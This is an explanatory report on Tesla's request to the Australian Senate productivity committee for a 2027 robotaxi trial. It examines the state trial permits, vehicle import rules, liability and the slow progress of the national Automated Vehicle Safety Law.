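# Tesla's request for robotaxi trials in Australia in 2027

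## What did Tesla ask Australia for?

In October 2026 Tesla, the American electric car maker, asked the Australian government to support a trial of self-driving vehicles on public roads in 2027. It made the request in a submission dated 16 October to the Senate Select Committee on Productivity in Australia, which published the document on 28 October. Self-driving vehicles are not yet legal for general use on Australian roads. The federal government is preparing a national law to change that, the Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL), and Tesla wants to start testing before it takes effect.

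Tesla has only made a request so far. At the end of October, it still could not test its driverless car on Australian roads, according to *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026), an article in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

### The recommendations

Tesla's main recommendation, as Information Age quoted it, was to "support an autonomous vehicle trial in 2027". Tesla wants permits to run the tests on public roads. Australian regulators use the term "automated vehicle" for what Tesla calls an autonomous vehicle, which can do the whole driving task without human input for all or part of a journey.

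Tesla also recommended that the federal government work with industry to approve local trials "until such time that the national regulatory framework for AVs is in place". That may not happen until 2029, the year Tesla gives for the expected start of the AVSL.

Tesla also wants the federal, state and territory governments to bring the AVSL forward, ideally to 2027, by coordinating more closely and moving ahead with the technical standards. It complained that the National Transport Commission (NTC), which develops model transport laws for Australia's governments, first proposed a framework in 2016 and that progress "remains fragmented". Information Age reported that Tesla supported its case by citing lives saved, more than $10 billion in benefits, and 160 million kilometres that drivers in Australia and New Zealand had covered with its supervised system switched on.

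Permits for an interim trial would matter much less if the AVSL did arrive in 2027. Tesla seems to be asking for both as a hedge. It would prefer to have the law early, but if the law comes later, it wants to be able to run robotaxis before then.

Tesla has lobbied the Australian government on vehicle rules before. Tesla (2024) responded to the government's consultation on the national framework in June of that year, one of 63 organisations and individuals to do so. In January 2025, the company proposed letting carmakers choose among recognised overseas standards, including the American and Japanese ones, instead of following the Australian Design Rules (ADRs). The ADRs are the national technical standards that vehicles must meet when first supplied in Australia.

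### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much Tesla is asking for depends on what counts as an automated vehicle. The National Transport Commission uses levels 0 to 5 from SAE J3016, an international standard from the engineering body SAE International.

| Level | Who or what drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; the car may warn or briefly intervene | Automatic emergency braking |
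| 1 | The car helps with steering or with speed, but not both at once | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed; the human watches and remains responsible | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) |
| 3 | The car drives itself in certain conditions; the human must take over when the system asks | Volkswagen's test cars in Hefei, China |
| 4 | The car drives itself within a set area or set conditions and needs no human to take over | Waymo's robotaxis |
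| 5 | The car drives itself anywhere a human could | None yet |

The important legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Everything up to Level 2 is driver assistance. According to the federal Department of Infrastructure, a driver using these features must keep watching and step in when safety requires it, and remains responsible for the vehicle. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the driving, and the human does not have to monitor the road while the system is running.

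Although FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 product that steers, brakes and navigates. *Tesla files for supervised Full Self-Driving approval with Taiwan regulator* (Shu, 2026) reports that Tesla stressed this Level 2 status when it applied for approval in Taiwan in June 2026. The 160 million kilometres in the Australian submission were therefore all driven with a responsible human at the wheel, whereas the trial would involve cars that drive themselves.

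Level 3 is still at the testing stage for some large manufacturers. Volkswagen's Chinese arm obtained a Level 3 test permit in Hefei in October 2026 and aims to deliver cars with the technology in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, already carries passengers at Level 4 in London, Tokyo and many American cities.

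A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and drives itself, with no human driver responsible for the trip. In practice, that means Level 4 automation or above. Companies often test such cars first with a safety driver, who rides in the vehicle and can take over.

### What the request leaves open

The passages of Tesla's submission that Information Age quoted don't mention a city, vehicle, fleet size, safety drivers or paid rides. An "autonomous vehicle trial" could therefore mean anything from a few cars with Tesla staff behind the wheel and no passengers to a driverless taxi service open to the public. The risks of these are very different, so a government weighing the request would want to know which one Tesla meant.

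The word "robotaxi" does not appear in the quoted passages either, only in the magazine's headline and the reporter's own text. It is still a natural reading, because Tesla's ride service in the United States is called Robotaxi. Tesla also released the service's app in Australia, as The Driven's *Tesla surprises many in Australia with quiet launch of Robotaxi app* (2025) reported that December. However, the app's release is weak evidence of what Tesla would put on the road in 2027.

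The two obvious candidates for the vehicle are the Model Y, an ordinary midsize SUV that Tesla has adapted for its robotaxi service, and the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024 and put it on the streets of Austin, Texas, in September 2026. Condon (2026) noted in *'A Storm of Cybercabs'* that the robotaxis Tesla ran in Austin before then have steering wheels and brake pedals. The controls are probably the biggest difference between the two vehicles for a cautious regulator, because a safety driver can take the wheel in a Model Y but not in a standard Cybercab.

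Even if Tesla named the Cybercab, the trial cars could still have steering wheels, because a version that a human can drive exists. Tesla has taken some Cybercabs to New Zealand for cold-weather testing, and the ones that local owners photographed there had steering wheels, according to CarExpert's *Tesla Cybercab spotted in New Zealand for cold weather testing*. The same article said that Tesla had not confirmed the Cybercab for Australia.

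### The Cybercab tour

In September 2026 Tesla began a tour to display a Cybercab in seven Australian cities, starting at its showroom in Alexandria, an inner suburb of Sydney, and continuing towards the end of the year. *Look, Ma, No Hands! Tesla's Paint-Free Cybercab Tours Australia*, by the motoring writer Zurvas (2026), describes a gold-tinged coupe with doors that swing upwards and a plastic body with the colour mixed in, so there is no paint to scratch. The car has no steering wheel, pedals, side mirrors or view to the rear. A 21-inch touchscreen replaces the dashboard, and on the display car it ran software similar to that in the Model 3 and Model Y.

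The Cybercab was on static display. Tesla could show it in a showroom but could not drive it on a public road, and Zurvas did not get to sit inside. The Australian tour began some weeks before the date on the submission and may have been groundwork for a trial. But Tesla also showed the car in Tokyo, Osaka and Nagoya in the same month, according to the schedule on its *Cybercab Japan Tour* page, so the Australian stops may have been ordinary marketing across the region.

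### What the Senate inquiry can do

The Senate voted on 4 November 2025 to set up the committee. Its broad terms of reference, on the Parliament of Australia's *Select Committee on Productivity in Australia* page, include the history of Australian productivity growth and a long-term strategy for spreading the population between cities and regions. In *Senate Establishes Select Committee into Productivity*, the Liberal senator Bragg (2025) listed the role of technology among the drivers of productivity that the committee would examine, along with competition law, tax and regulation. The inclusion of technology allowed Tesla to raise robotaxis with the committee.

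A select committee of this kind invites submissions, questions witnesses and reports to the Senate with recommendations. Centre for Future Work's *Opening remarks to the Select Committee on Productivity in Australia* (2026), for instance, records an appearance by representatives of a think tank in August 2026. The committee cannot issue permits, change road rules or oblige ministers to do either. Even if it adopted all of Tesla's recommendations, the company would gain a useful endorsement but no new right to test cars.

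The committee usually publishes the submissions it accepts, as its secretary, Youhorn (2025), explained in *Invitation to make a submission*. Acceptance makes a submission a committee document and gives it the protection of parliamentary privilege, but neither acceptance nor publication signals that the committee agrees with Tesla's submission.

Tesla's submission is dated almost eight months after submissions closed on 20 February 2026, and sixteen days after the final report was due on 30 September. Youhorn had warned that the committee might refuse late submissions unless it had granted an extension. The committee published Tesla's at the end of October, so presumably the inquiry was still running and the reporting date had moved. No final report or government reply to one had come to light by early December 2026.

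The government may take a while to reply to the productivity committee. In one inquiry by the Senate's economics committees, the last public hearing was in March 2024, and the Parliament of Australia's *Government Response* (2026) page lists the government's answer in March 2026. At that pace, a reply to the productivity committee would come well after 2027, when Tesla wants its trial.

### Who controls cars and who controls roads

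The power to approve a trial lies elsewhere, divided between two levels of government. Roughly, the federal government decides which vehicles may enter the market, and the six states and two main territories decide how people may use them on the road.

The federal government regulates vehicles when they are first supplied, under the Road Vehicle Standards Act 2018 and the Australian Design Rules (ADRs). The states and territories handle registration, enforcement and insurance. They also make the road rules, mostly by copying a model text that the National Transport Commission (NTC) maintains. The NTC wrote the current text with Levels 0 to 2 of driving automation in mind, so the text doesn't properly provide for a car without a driver.

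A vehicle can meet one set of rules and fail the other. An official in the Department of Infrastructure gave the example of a Tesla feature called NOA, in an email that the department later released under freedom of information law. The official wrote that the federal standard for steering systems covered which steering functions a new car could have. But state and territory laws at the time banned any automated control system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so drivers could not use NOA in Australia.

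Driver assistance has since been easier to introduce. In the University of Melbourne's *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here*, academics object that once a car meets the ADRs, its manufacturer can switch on or alter automated features with a software update, without first showing that they work safely in local traffic and weather. Tesla turned on FSD (Supervised) for Australian customers in September 2025, but it cannot introduce a robotaxi in the same way because current law depends on a human driver being responsible for the vehicle.

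Tesla would need a trial permit, meaning permission or an exemption from a state or territory to test an automated vehicle on its roads. The National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle trial guidelines* set out what the local transport agencies typically require, and companies and research bodies have already run trials in Australia under such arrangements. Tesla put its case for permits to the federal government, through a federal committee, but the federal government cannot open roads to driverless cars without the agreement of the relevant state or territory. It can still help, for example by letting in a vehicle that does not meet the ADRs or by bringing the states together, and the call for better coordination suggests that Tesla knows this.

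On 21 November 2025, Australia's transport ministers agreed to allow conditional deployment, the limited operation of automated vehicles in selected places, from 2027. The National Transport Commission says the timing depends on each state and territory updating its own legislation. The agreement covers any company that qualifies and does not give Tesla a permit, but Tesla chose the same year for its trial that ministers had already planned to let the first automated vehicles into service.

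## Could Tesla run a trial under today's law?

Tesla could run a trial under today's law if a state or territory grants it a permit. According to the National Transport Commission, companies can already apply for trials of any size, including commercial ones. How many approvals Tesla would need depends mostly on the car. A Model Y with a safety driver would need little or no new federal approval, while a Cybercab without a steering wheel would need federal approval just to enter the country for road tests.

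### Importing the car

The Road Vehicle Standards Act 2018 makes it an offence to import a road vehicle without approval. A car for regular road use has to be on the Register of Approved Vehicles (RAV), a public database of vehicles cleared for the Australian market. Manufacturers usually add their cars to it through a type approval, which covers a whole model. The cars normally have to meet the Australian Design Rules (ADRs), but exceptions are possible. Section 16 of the Act, as first published (Australian Government, 2018), covers adding non-compliant vehicles to the register.

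Companies can also import test cars without entering them on the register. The Department of Infrastructure's *Guide to non-RAV entry import approvals* (2025) describes an approval for vehicles that a company wants only for testing or market evaluation. The cars must stay off public roads except in "exceptional circumstances", which can include regular road use if the state registration authority or the conditions of the approval control it. One application can sometimes cover up to 30 identical vehicles, and the department decides within 30 business days, not counting time spent waiting for further information.

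The applicant must file a test plan that describes how and where it will test the vehicle, who will operate it and what will happen to it afterwards. A company without a type approval must also show that the state supports the road use in principle, according to the Department of Infrastructure's appendix on test vehicles. A company with a type approval can skip this step, which should help Tesla because it already sells cars in Australia.

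Under the usual conditions of approval, the company can't sell the car during the test, and only its staff, its contractors or people they supervise may drive it. Afterwards the company generally has to export or destroy the car, unless the department allows it onto the register. Another standard condition requires a label that the driver can see, so the department would probably have to adapt its conditions for a car without a driver.

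The same type of approval is available for public exhibitions of cars that people can't readily buy in Australia. Tesla may have used it to bring in the Cybercab now on tour, but an approval limited to exhibition would not cover road tests.

### Registration

The next step is registration, which each state decides. In New South Wales, the minister decides whether a trial car needs registration, a permit for unregistered vehicles, or neither. Victoria accepts cars with Australian or overseas registration and requires an unregistered vehicle permit for the rest. Queensland prefers to register trial cars so that they are identifiable and carry compulsory injury insurance.

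A state may refuse to register a car that fails safety-related ADRs, even if the car has an import approval. New South Wales has the clearest way around this, since its minister can order the roads agency to register a trial car despite the usual rules.

### The state trial laws

Four states show how much the trial permit varies.

| State | Legal basis | Who decides | Can the car run with nobody inside? |
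|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Part 5.6 of the Road Transport Act 2013 | The minister | Yes, if the minister waives the safety driver |
| Victoria | Road Safety Act 1986 and its regulations | The transport department | Yes, the permit scheme allows for it |
| South Australia | Part 4A of the Motor Vehicles Act 1959 | The minister | It depends on the exemption that the minister grants |
| Queensland | General powers to grant exemptions | The transport department | Only with a specific exemption |

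The *Transport Legislation Amendment (Automated Vehicle Trials and Innovation) Act 2017* set up the New South Wales trial scheme. The minister approves a trial by an order in the Government Gazette. The order sets the trial period and the roads, and can cover every road in the state. The minister can consider approvals in other states, add conditions at any time, and suspend or revoke the approval for any reason.

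Transport for NSW assesses the application and makes a recommendation to the minister, according to Startup Daily's *Google-backed Waymo's looking at testing its self-driving taxis in NSW* (2025). The applicant must show that it has a safety management plan and insurance, complies with the national trial guidelines, and consents to hand over certain data from the car's black box, according to *Approval of Automotive Technology Trial*, a page on the permit from ABLIS, the federal business licence service.

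New South Wales and Victoria call a safety driver a "vehicle supervisor". In New South Wales, the supervisor must hold a full Australian licence, have the minister's written approval, and sit where they can take control or stop the car in an emergency. Someone in a Cybercab whose only control is a stop button could arguably meet the last requirement. The minister can also allow a trial without a supervisor.

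Victoria requires an automated driving system (ADS) permit for anyone who runs a car in automated mode as part of a trial, according to Transport Victoria's *Automated vehicles* page. The applicant files a form, a safety management plan, evidence of public liability insurance and, for an imported test car, the federal import approval. ABLIS's *Automated Driving Systems Permit* page lists a maximum duration of three years.

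VicRoads' *Automated Driving System (ADS) permit scheme* (2018), a guide from Victoria's roads agency, says the permit lists each car and supervisor, and its conditions specify where the cars may drive themselves. The permit is suspended automatically if the agency learns that someone has stolen a trial car or tampered with its driving system. *Victoria's automated driving system (ADS) permit scheme* (2019), a paper for the Australasian College of Road Safety, describes the scheme as covering operation "with or without a human 'driver'".

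South Australia legislated first. Its *Motor Vehicles (Trials of Automotive Technologies) Amendment Act 2016* lets the minister authorise a trial and exempt it from the Motor Vehicles Act and other Acts. It also covers insurance and reporting to Parliament. Mondaq's *Rise of the machines*, a commentary on the original bill, says the minister would announce the details of each trial in the Gazette. On its *Trials of Automotive Technologies* page, the state's Department for Infrastructure and Transport urges applicants to make contact early and offers support with importing test vehicles.

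Queensland had no special trial law in June 2020, when its Department of Transport and Main Roads described the state's system to the National Transport Commission. The department used existing powers to exempt trials from some vehicle standards, registration requirements and road rules, according to its *DTMR Response to the NTC's Review of the Guidelines* (2020).

An applicant in Queensland also needs the local council's support, which could complicate a trial that crosses council boundaries. Business Queensland's *Apply for an automated vehicle trial permit* page allows up to four weeks to assess a complete application. Business Queensland's *Automated vehicle trial application checklist* includes maps, dates, the level of automation and, for a car without an Australian compliance plate, a report on which ADRs it meets.

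### What the national guidelines require

States use common guidelines to decide what conditions to put on a trial, although Victoria has its own version. The common guidelines are the National Transport Commission's *Guidelines for trials of automated vehicles in Australia* (2023), written with Austroads, the association of transport agencies, and updated in 2025. They are mainly about safety, and applicants have to address each criterion or explain why it does not apply.

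The safety management plan must cover risks to passengers and other road users, system failures, hacking and encounters with emergency services. The company must describe how it will keep the car within the conditions its ADS can handle, and how the car will reach a safe state, such as a stop, if it leaves those conditions. If the car has a safety driver, the plan must also cover the driver's training, fatigue and inattention. A human driver must be in the car unless the state grants a specific exemption. State agencies may accept test results from elsewhere, so Tesla could offer evidence from its American service.

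The reporting rules are fairly strict. The company must send an initial report within 24 hours of a serious incident and a full one within seven days. A serious incident is any crash involving a trial car, or any breach of the law, such as speeding or running a red light. The full report must contain enough data to reconstruct what happened, which may include the car's speed, braking and sensor readings and whether the ADS was on. Near misses, emergency takeovers and public complaints go into monthly reports. The company must also report the results at the end of the trial.

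Software updates could be a problem for Tesla, which uses them to change how its cars drive. If an update substantially changes a trial car's performance, the agency has to reassess the safety plan and may require a new approval.

The state agency also limits the number of cars and sets a fixed time limit, though most states can extend it. The National Transport Commission says the process is not for large-scale commercial deployment. Tesla could probably run a modest pilot this way but not a citywide service, which would require conditional deployment or the AVSL.

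### Fares

A trial can charge fares. The guidelines allow for trial cars that work as taxis or rideshare vehicles, and nothing in the New South Wales trial law of 2017 forbids it. Booking and fare arrangements in the state's public trials vary between operators, according to Transport for NSW's *Automated vehicle trials* page.

A trial permit does not replace a taxi or hire-car licence. Unless Tesla gets an exemption, it still has to follow the state's passenger transport laws, and federal disability standards may apply too. Queensland, the most explicit state on this point, requires any applicant that plans to carry passengers to show how it meets the state's passenger transport Act, regulation and standard, as well as the federal Disability Standards for Accessible Public Transport. The requirement depends on carrying passengers, so it would apply to free rides too.

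Victoria's permit page has no separate rule on fares. In South Australia, whether Tesla could charge fares would depend on what the minister exempts. In either state, Tesla would want to settle the passenger licence alongside the trial permit, because the permit would not by itself allow it to sell rides.

### Who is liable after a crash

In Victoria, the permit holder counts as the driver while the car is in automated mode, so the company is responsible for any traffic offence during that time. The supervisor still has to stay alert, much like someone supervising a learner driver, and becomes the driver when automated mode is off.

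In New South Wales, by contrast, the supervisor of a trial car counts as its driver unless the minister orders otherwise. Section 148S of the state's *Road Transport Act 2013* lets the minister choose the company instead, for example, or nobody at all. So if a trial Model Y ran a red light in automated mode, Tesla would be responsible in Melbourne, but the employee in the car could be responsible in Sydney.

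Compensation for injuries is less certain. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that Australia's motor accident schemes assume a human driver and will need significant changes. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads said in 2020 that nobody had yet tested whether compulsory insurance would cover people hurt in an automated vehicle trial. Queensland therefore requires extra insurance of at least $20 million that expressly covers injury and death.

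New South Wales also requires at least $20 million of public liability insurance. The company must either hold a compulsory injury policy or agree to cover claims against the Nominal Defendant, which handles claims involving uninsured vehicles. The national guidelines aim to leave anyone injured in a trial no worse off than if a human had been driving. That aim doesn't settle how the insurer, Tesla and the safety driver would divide the bill if they disagreed about what caused the injury.

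### What earlier trials did

Companies and researchers have run trials in every state and territory, according to the National Transport Commission. The documented trials were mostly small, and several used shuttles instead of cars.

In Queensland, an EasyMile shuttle ran on public roads on Karragarra Island for six months from late 2019. The state transport department and the Queensland University of Technology also tested a modified Renault Zoe at Level 4 in Logan and Ipswich, at up to 50 km/h. The Zoe drove on set roads with engineers supervising, after extensive testing away from traffic. iTnews' *Queensland debuts "most advanced" driverless car in Oz* put the car's cost at $1.5 million.

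New South Wales announced a two-year shuttle trial at Sydney Olympic Park when it passed its trial law, according to NRSPP, a road safety partnership. The minister has since used the law for different kinds of trials. The NSW Government Gazette's *Ministerial (Automated Vehicle Trial* (2019) approved an EasyMile trial for a driverless vehicle summit, and its *Ministerial (Automated Vehicle Trial* (2023) amended a University of Sydney trial.

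Victoria gave its first ADS permit, along with a $2.3 million grant, to the German engineering company Bosch for tests on high-speed rural roads. MHD Supply Chain's *Open-road automated vehicle trials to start in Victoria* (2019) described the tests as the first on-road trial under the permit scheme. South Australia had planned a demonstration on Adelaide's Southern Expressway before it had a trial law. InDaily's *Laws will allow driverless car trials on open SA roads* (2015) explained that this was possible because the road would be closed to traffic.

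Queensland's biggest problem was with the vehicles themselves. The shuttles failed many ADRs, and the department worried more about what would happen to the people inside if another vehicle hit them than about how the shuttles drove. Some applicants had no clear aim, and many couldn't document their earlier testing. Insurance was hard to find, although every trial eventually got it.

Tesla has an advantage here because it makes ordinary passenger cars and has run robotaxis elsewhere. But its submission is vague about the trial's aim, and a state would want that spelled out. None of these trials is a close precedent for a fleet of robotaxis in city traffic.

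### A Model Y and a Cybercab compared

The table shows how the same steps apply to two possible trial cars, a right-hand-drive Model Y with a safety driver and a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

| Step | Model Y | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Import and supply | Probably nothing new, if the hardware matches the cars Tesla already sells in Australia | A test-vehicle import approval, or entry on the register as a non-compliant vehicle |
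| Registration | Ordinary registration | The state may refuse, or may need to make special arrangements |
| Trial permit | Required; the safety driver meets the usual supervisor rule | Required, probably with an exemption from having a human driver |
| Insurance | Compulsory injury cover plus liability insurance | The same, but insurers may find the risk harder to price |
| Carrying passengers | State passenger transport rules and possibly disability standards | The same, with two seats and no driver to help people in or out |

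If Tesla fitted the Model Y with different hardware for the trial, it might need further approval for the modifications. Tesla could avoid needing a trial permit by using FSD (Supervised), but that wouldn't test whether the car can operate without a human driver.

The difficulty for the Cybercab is meeting the ADRs. There seems to be no public list of the ones it would fail. Judging by their subjects, the most likely conflicts are with ADR 90 on steering, ADR 31 on passenger-car brakes, ADR 18 on instruments, ADR 14 on rear-vision mirrors and ADR 93 on the driver's forward view. These rules are generally written for a car with someone at the controls looking out. Whether the Cybercab fails each one would depend on the exact wording and on any alternative the department accepts.

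Missing controls may be easier to excuse than poor crash protection. The Queensland department said it could more easily work around failures to do with the driver, such as those involving the steering column or instrument panel, than failures involving seatbelts, head restraints or collision protection. If Tesla can show that the Cybercab protects its passengers well, it has a reasonable case for an exemption. American regulators were still examining the design when paid rides began in Austin, according to International Business Times' *Tesla Starts Paid Cybercab Rides in Austin* (2026). An Australian official would probably want to know what they found.

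In its earlier submission to the *Australian Design Rules Harmonisation Review 2024-25* (2025), Tesla proposed letting manufacturers certify their own cars to overseas standards. That would help the Cybercab only where the overseas standard accepts a car without the usual controls.

A Cybercab with a steering wheel and pedals would avoid some of these problems and could carry a safety driver. But the ones in New Zealand were left-hand drive, as CarExpert noted, so they would still be unusual on Australian roads. Tesla would probably have to import them as test vehicles too.

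### Which government has to agree

A single state could approve the Model Y trial on its own, without a new federal law, and could allow paid rides if Tesla met the passenger transport rules. To test in several states, Tesla would need each one's approval, although the guidelines let it name them all in its application.

Before Tesla could trial the standard Cybercab, the federal department would have to approve its import, and a state would then have to allow it on the road without a human driver. The other part of Tesla's request, an earlier AVSL, also needs federal action, and the states would have to update their own laws to go with it.

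No Tesla application for a trial permit had become public by early December 2026. The New South Wales trial law requires the minister to publish approvals but not applications, so Tesla could have applied there without the public knowing. In a mailing-list post, Daniel (2025) passed on a statement that the Victorian government had not approved a trial Tesla conducted earlier that year. This is weak, second-hand evidence, and Tesla would not have needed an ADS permit if the car was using only driver assistance.

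## What will the national law change, and when?

Tesla needs the Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL), not just a trial permit, to run robotaxis as a lasting business across Australia. The AVSL would make a corporation responsible for the driving instead of a human. Transport ministers have agreed on the law's main features and on a first step in 2027, but the law does not exist yet. In November 2026, the Department of Infrastructure said it was still developing it.

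### How the law would work

Under the national law, the corporation responsible for an automated driving system (ADS) would be its Automated Driving System Entity (ADSE). To be certified, the ADSE would have to show that it has the skills and capacity to keep the system safe for as long as the system is on the road.

The ADSE could be a carmaker or a technology developer. Waymo (2024) supported this approach in its response to the government's consultation. Tesla makes both its cars and their software, so it would probably be the ADSE for its own robotaxis. Waymo installs its system in other companies' cars, such as the Jaguar I-PACE, and could be the ADSE for those cars.

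After certification, the ADSE would owe a general safety duty for the design life of the system, according to the National Transport Commission's *Keeping the Automated Driving System safe when it is on-road*. More specific duties, reporting obligations and rules on information would support the general duty. The duty's length matters because software updates can change how a car drives years after it enters the market. Tesla said in 2024 that it updated its cars' software every two to three weeks.

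A new federal regulator would oversee the ADSEs. It could investigate them, assess their systems and enforce the law after a breach. It would keep a public register of the ADSE responsible for each system. The consultation questions that Tesla answered cover other parts of the law's design, including a safety management system, a protocol for dealing with police and emergency services, and the suspension or cancellation of a company's certification.

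The law would eventually apply to trucks as well as cars, according to *Consultation open on automated vehicle legislation*, a notice to members from the heavy vehicle industry's association, HVIA.

The federal law would depend on changes in the states and territories, which would have to set rules for people who use automated vehicles, give police power to deal with these vehicles at the roadside, and adapt their registration and insurance systems. The National Transport Commission (NTC) is responsible for the common policies and model law they would follow.

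### One crash under both sets of rules

If a privately owned Model Y using FSD (Supervised) turns right at an intersection in Brisbane and hits a cyclist, the person behind the wheel is responsible for operating the car. The police would want to know whether that person was watching the road and why they did not brake. The driver could be charged even though the software was steering.

If the AVSL were in force and the car were a robotaxi with its ADS switched on, the passenger would not be driving and would have no duty to watch the road. The ADSE would be responsible for the driving, and the police or the cyclist's lawyer could find its name on the public register. The regulator could then investigate whether the company had met its safety duty, for example by asking how it had tested that kind of turn and whether it should have recognised the danger from earlier near misses.

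The crash would probably not be enough to prove a breach. The National Transport Commission refers to cases where an ADSE "has taken all reasonably practicable measures" and something still goes wrong, which suggests that the law would judge the company by its precautions. But a breach could have much wider consequences than one by a human driver, because suspending an ADSE's certification could stop every car that uses the same system.

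Other people could share the blame. A mechanic might have knocked a sensor out of line, or a remote worker might have given the car bad advice. The 2024 consultation asked whether repairers should have their own safety duties, and whether the ADSE should be responsible for remote operation that supports its system. If the car had a steering wheel and someone grabbed it just before the crash, investigators would need the car's data to work out who was in control.

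The cyclist's compensation would come separately, mainly from the state's motor accident injury scheme. The states intend to adapt these schemes in time for the AVSL.

### How the target date moved

Tesla dates the framework to 2016, which is about right. In November of that year, Carsales' *Australia a potential test-bed for automated vehicles* (2016) reported that ministers had endorsed an NTC policy paper on reforms for automated vehicles. A year later, ministers set a goal to have the whole regulatory system ready by 2020, according to GovTech Review's *Step forward with automated vehicle reforms* (2017).

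The early decisions were about getting safe cars into the market. In November 2018, the National Transport Commission announced in *Transport ministers endorse safety assurance approach for the introduction of automated vehicles* that ministers had agreed on how to approve automated vehicles at first supply. The approach used 11 safety criteria, Truck and Bus reported in *Ministers Endorse Safety Approach for Automated*. Much of the work on keeping the cars safe after first supply remained to be done.

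The NTC drafted an assessment of the options for this later stage in June 2020, the year the whole system was supposed to be ready. Ministers considered more detailed proposals in May 2021 and chose a federal law in February 2022, according to *The regulatory framework for automated vehicles in Australia* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2022). The *16th ITMM Communique* (Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting, 2022) said they planned to decide on drafting instructions late that year. The new target for the rules was 2026, according to Collie's *Australian self-driving vehicle regulations due by 2026* in CarExpert.

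The government was still consulting on the law's design in 2024. It released a paper on 22 April and received 63 submissions. *Wheels in motion*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, summarises the paper. The NTC has since reported on the consultation and says it is translating the agreed policies into legislation.

The Department of Infrastructure's *2024–27 National Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Action Plan* (2025) set the next timetable in October 2025. Within the 2024–27 period, the federal government was to introduce the AVSL, bring it into force and set up the regulator, and the states were to change their own laws. However, the AVSL's timing depended on the dates the transport ministers agreed.

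The 2027 date that Tesla requested for the AVSL was within the governments' own plan, so the request was less radical than Tesla made it sound by calling it two years early.

### What ministers decided in November 2025

On 21 November 2025, a month after the action plan came out, the federal, state and territory ministers agreed on what they called a new approach, which "will enable conditional deployment of automated vehicles in select locations from 2027" (Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting, 2025). They described this "as a first step, with full national AV readiness as soon as practical thereafter". The whole timetable is "subject to each jurisdiction's capabilities".

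Conditional deployment falls between a trial and full operation.

| | Trial | Conditional deployment | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Possible now | From 2027, in places that are ready | No date; "as soon as practical" after the first step |
| Purpose | To test a vehicle | To put vehicles into use in limited places | To allow ordinary commercial use across the country |
| Legal basis | A state or territory trial permit | Updated state and territory laws; the role of the AVSL at this stage is unclear | The AVSL and matching state and territory laws |
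| Who answers for the driving | Depends on the state and the permit | Ministers have not said | The ADSE |

The communique does not list locations or conditions, and ministers did not say who would choose the locations, how many cars a company could run or whether it could charge fares. The National Transport Commission says the states and territories have to build the capabilities to support safe operation, as well as update their laws. The earliest possible start is therefore 2027, and some states could begin well after others.

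Information Age quoted a 2029 date for the Automated Vehicle Safety Law from Tesla's submission, but governments don't seem to have published that date. It could still fit the ministers' decision if selected places open in 2027 under state laws and interim arrangements, and the full federal scheme follows two years later.

If conditional deployment needed the AVSL to be in force, the two dates would conflict, and either the law would have to start well before 2029 or the first vehicles would have to wait. Ministers could clear this up by stating which law will apply in 2027. Until they do, Tesla has a good reason to ask for a trial, because a trial does not depend on which law that is.

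### The UN regulation and the missing bill

The clearest progress in 2026 came in June, when the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which writes technical rules that many countries adopt, agreed on a regulation for automated driving systems. Australia plans to copy it into a new national vehicle standard. The Department of Infrastructure says this standard will govern the systems' design, while the AVSL will cover their safety in use.

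The agreement came sooner than officials had expected. The Department of Infrastructure's *2024 Annual Progress Report* said the UN working group was aiming for the end of 2026. Australia took part in the negotiations and liaised between the groups drafting the rules, so it should know the text well, but it still has to write the national standard. A car that meets the UN rules for its driving system could also fail other Australian Design Rules (ADRs). The department is reviewing those rules for barriers to automated vehicles, which could help a car like the Cybercab.

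The Australian law has made less visible progress. The Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting (2026) on 29 May discussed fuel supply, freight, road safety and e-mobility devices, but its communique has no item on automated vehicles. The ministers planned to meet again in the second half of the year. No communique from a later meeting and no draft bill had been found by early December 2026.

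The missing agenda item makes a complete national scheme in 2027 look unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the work has stopped, since officials prepare laws between meetings. The federal Parliament would still have to pass the bill, the government would have to set up the regulator, and companies would have to get certified. The states and territories would also need time to change their laws. Conditional deployment in one or two well-prepared states seems much more plausible in 2027.

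### Why governments want rules first

The governments argue that automated vehicles could bring new risks that companies would not deal with properly on their own. The Office of Impact Analysis, which reviews the case for new federal regulation, recorded this as the reason for acting. It also noted that a federal law had the highest net benefits of the four options originally considered.

Another reason for a national law is legal certainty. Paul Retter, then the NTC's chief executive, said in First 5000's *State transport ministers coordinate new laws for automated vehicles* that one was needed "to know who is in control" of a vehicle at any time. Without it, a car's legal driver might change when it crosses from New South Wales into Victoria, as can already happen in trials.

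Governments also wanted to follow the UN rules where possible. The Department of Infrastructure says that matching international standards reduces the barriers to bringing vehicles into Australia. This makes sense for a country that imports its cars, because a manufacturer may not redesign a robotaxi for a fairly small market. But following the UN rules also made part of the Australian timetable depend on negotiations overseas.

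This caution is typical of Australia, according to an interviewee in Changing Lanes' *Driving Automation in Australia*, who said the country tries to reduce the safety and social risks of a new technology before allowing it, rather than simply letting it happen.

There is a strong case for having rules before robotaxis spread across the country, because someone has to be responsible for the driving when there is no driver. The case for keeping out small, closely watched services is weaker, because states can already control them through permit conditions. Ministers seem to have partly accepted this when they agreed to start with selected locations. The reasons for having rules first also don't explain why a system due in 2020 still has no published bill in late 2026.

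### Is progress "fragmented"?

Tesla's complaint is partly right, but "slow" describes the national framework better than "fragmented". All the governments agreed in 2022 to use one federal law. One body coordinates the work, and one plan assigns each task to a government or agency. The Department of Infrastructure's progress report also describes an advisory group and a legislation working group that bring the governments together.

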